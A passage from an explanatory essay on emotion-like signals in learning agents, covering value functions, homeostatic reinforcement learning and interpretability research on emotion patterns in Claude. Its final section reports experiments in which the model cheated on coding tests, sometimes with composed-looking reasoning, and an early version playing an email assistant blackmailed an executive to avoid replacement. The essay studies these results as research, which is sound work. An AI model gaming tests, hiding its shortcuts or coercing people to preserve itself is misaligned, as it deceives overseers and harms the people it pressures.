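where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the agent moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it can calculate how much better or worse things went than it expected:

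$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Suppose the ticket agent gets a reward of 1 for a trip without complaints, and its value function values a half-finished booking at 0.9. The agent then picks the train with the four-minute change, and the value drops to 0.5. Ignoring the small effect of $\gamma$, $\delta$ is −0.4. The agent can learn from this immediately instead of waiting a month for the complaint, and it can tell which choice was bad. Sutskever's example is a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong.

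AI systems have used value functions for decades. AlphaZero's prediction of the final result is one, and the espresso robots' estimate of how long a job will take is in effect another. Sutskever said that value functions played little part in training language models at the time. He expected this to change, but he said that a value function only speeds up learning, and that a system could eventually learn the same things without one. That is true in principle, but an agent that needs 40 million bookings to learn something will never learn it in practice.

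*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much we can conclude from the patient's story. The damage may have affected his thinking as well as his emotions, and it's hard to see how someone with no emotion could function even as well as he did. The same doubt applies to EVR.

### Priority, urgency and exploration

A value function estimates how good a situation is, but an agent also has to decide what to deal with first. In 1967 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued that any system with several goals and limited time needs a way to interrupt itself, and that emotion does this for people. For example, a driver who is thinking about dinner will drop that thought when a child runs into the road.

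Urgency differs from value because it depends on how much would be lost by waiting. Suppose the ticket agent has to book a £400 hotel and a £60 train. Over the next hour, the hotel price will rise by £1 and the train fare by £30. The agent should book the train first, even though the hotel is the bigger purchase. It can work this out with one line of code, without feeling anxious.

Curiosity and boredom help people decide when to stop doing what has worked and try something else. Programmers often handle this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. One standard rule chooses the option with the highest value of

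$$\bar r+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the option's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. Suppose the agent has used one booking site 80 times with 80% success and another four times with 75%. The first scores 1.13 and the second 2.24, so the agent tries the second again. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience with a site. Players in the card game face the same choice, and Maia and McClelland think this is why many sometimes took cards from decks they believed were worse.

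Evolution gave people these signals together, so people don't have to program them separately. Sutskever thinks human emotions are fairly simple, and that this keeps them useful in a world very unlike the one they evolved in. They can also mislead, as hunger does where food is plentiful. Bechara and colleagues note that in some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

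### Reward as a return to balance

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns a reward. In Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), the reward depends on what the body needs at the time. Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a healthy level, called the set point. If the set point is $h^*$ and the current level is $h_t$, the distance is $D_t=|h^*-h_t|$, and the reward is the amount by which an action reduces that distance:

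$$r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}$$

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. An animal at level 4 that eats goes to level 7, so its distance from the set point falls from 6 to 3 and it gets a reward of 3. If an animal at level 9 eats the same meal, it goes to level 12. Its distance rises from 1 to 2, so its reward is −1.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks these rewards is also keeping its body stable. The reason is easy to see if we add up all future rewards and discount later ones by $\gamma$. Most of the terms combine, leaving

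$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The animal can't change its starting distance, $D_0$, so it can increase its total reward only by staying closer to the set point in future. The discount is essential because without it, the rewards over any period would add up to the starting distance minus the final one, and an animal could go hungry for a month without reducing its total reward, as long as it ended the month full.

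This simple version doesn't account for urgency, since a meal earns 3 whether the animal is at level 1 or level 4. If we square the distance from the set point of 10, the meal earns 45 at level 1 and 27 at level 4, so food matters more to a hungrier animal. Squaring can also rank different needs. If the animal is at 4 for food and 8 for water, and both have a set point of 10, the meal earns 27 and a drink that adds 2 earns only 4.

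According to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), researchers have used the theory to model risk aversion, cocaine addiction and tolerance to alcohol. The equations don't require a living body, though. The ticket agent could have a set point for the money left in the month's travel budget, which would make a £20 saving more valuable when the budget was nearly gone. The office would still have to choose the set point, and a bad choice would cause the same problems as any other flawed reward.

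### Can anything matter to a machine that can't die?

Some researchers think that a set point chosen by somebody else misses what is important about emotion. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson argued that a living thing must constantly rebuild itself to keep existing. Sugar is good for a bacterium, regardless of what anyone else thinks, because the bacterium would die without energy. But a chess program is no worse off after losing a game, so winning matters only to people.

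Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied this argument to robots in 2009. They accepted that a robot can have a body, sense its surroundings and act on them, but argued that its goals still come from its designers unless it also has to maintain itself as a living thing does. In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that could be damaged, with sensors throughout, and making the robots keep themselves in good condition. Such a machine would have something like an interest of its own, which they thought might make it more flexible in new situations.

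The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his view, the brain's most basic task is to regulate the body, and feelings are how we experience that regulation. But he says intelligence can exist without consciousness, so his argument doesn't count against the generality claim.

Thompson's argument is also mainly about whether anything matters to a machine, but a machine can act on a ranking that doesn't matter to it. The ticket agent can rate a missed connection as far worse than an extra £5 on the fare and choose trains accordingly, so its ranking serves the function of worry without the feeling. By contrast, on Damasio's account, the gambling patients had plenty at stake in life but lacked a working signal.

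Man and Damasio suggest that a vulnerable machine might cope better with situations nobody planned for. This seems the most promising form of the argument. A living thing can judge anything it meets by whether it helps or harms its survival, while a designer has to think of rewards in advance. But survival is little guide to much of human work, such as deciding which theorem is worth proving or how to account for a lease. People learn the standards for such work mostly from other people, and a language model can learn many of them from text. Man and Damasio proposed their idea without testing it. The obvious test would be to train two similar robots, only one of which had to keep itself intact, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks.

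Developers could also make software perishable, for instance by deleting any agent that runs out of money. Thompson could fairly reply that such an agent still doesn't build and repair itself from within. But that objection is about how the agent got its goals, and he would need to explain why their origin should make the agent worse at its job.

### Emotion representations in language models

Patel asked Sutskever whether a model might pick up something like human emotion from its training text. Sutskever thought this was possible but not obvious. Later experiments suggest that models pick up at least part of it.

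*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. The researchers found them much as Lindsey had found the pattern for "dust", by comparing the model's activations on 1,200 short stories it had written about each emotion. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the dose rose to dangerous levels. Only the dose in the message changed, so the patterns were responding to more than emotional vocabulary.

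To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers injected them into the model, a technique called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then rated each activity from those choices using the Elo system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that turns an even choice into one the model would make 77% of the time. The "hostile" pattern lowered the rating by 303 points, which would reduce an even choice to 15%. The patterns therefore make options more or less attractive, which is part of what Damasio thought somatic markers do.

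Other researchers have found similar patterns in other models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that the patterns are consistent across several languages. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested, including GPT-2 from 2019. Steering can also just disrupt a model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model towards joy left its writing fluent, but pushing it towards anger produced mostly garbled swearing.

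Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found that some emotions improved a model's abilities and safety, and changed how agents behaved over several steps. Making an emotion stronger didn't always increase its effect. This fits research on people, who often do best when they are alert but not too agitated. The results suggest that emotion-like signals can help a machine, though it may still be able to manage without them.

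In the experiment closest to learning from failure, Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks with tests it could pass only by cheating. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes one attempt in which the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, peaked as the model considered a cheat, and faded once the cheat passed the tests. Across a set of such tasks, steering the model towards desperation made cheating more common, and steering it towards calm made cheating less common. When steered towards desperation, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed.

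The "desperate" pattern rises and falls much as a value estimate would if it tracked how badly things are going. But the model learned the pattern from human writing about how desperate people behave, which includes cutting corners, rather than from the results of its own choices, which is how a person learns a somatic marker. The summary also describes tests in which an early version of the model, playing an email assistant about to be replaced, blackmailed an executive 22% of the time. Steering the model towards desperation raised that rate too. Giving machines a stake in their own survival, as Man and Damasio suggest, could make such behaviour more likely.

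Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activations. The patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, though the model can draw on earlier text. A person can stay anxious for a week after a bad mistake and check everything twice. For a self-updating agent with frozen weights to stay cautious in this way, something in its notes would have to prompt it, and the wording might matter. The note "Allow 15 minutes for changes" would make it more careful with train connections. "The last three bookings failed and this one must not" might also make it more careful, or make it more likely to report success falsely.
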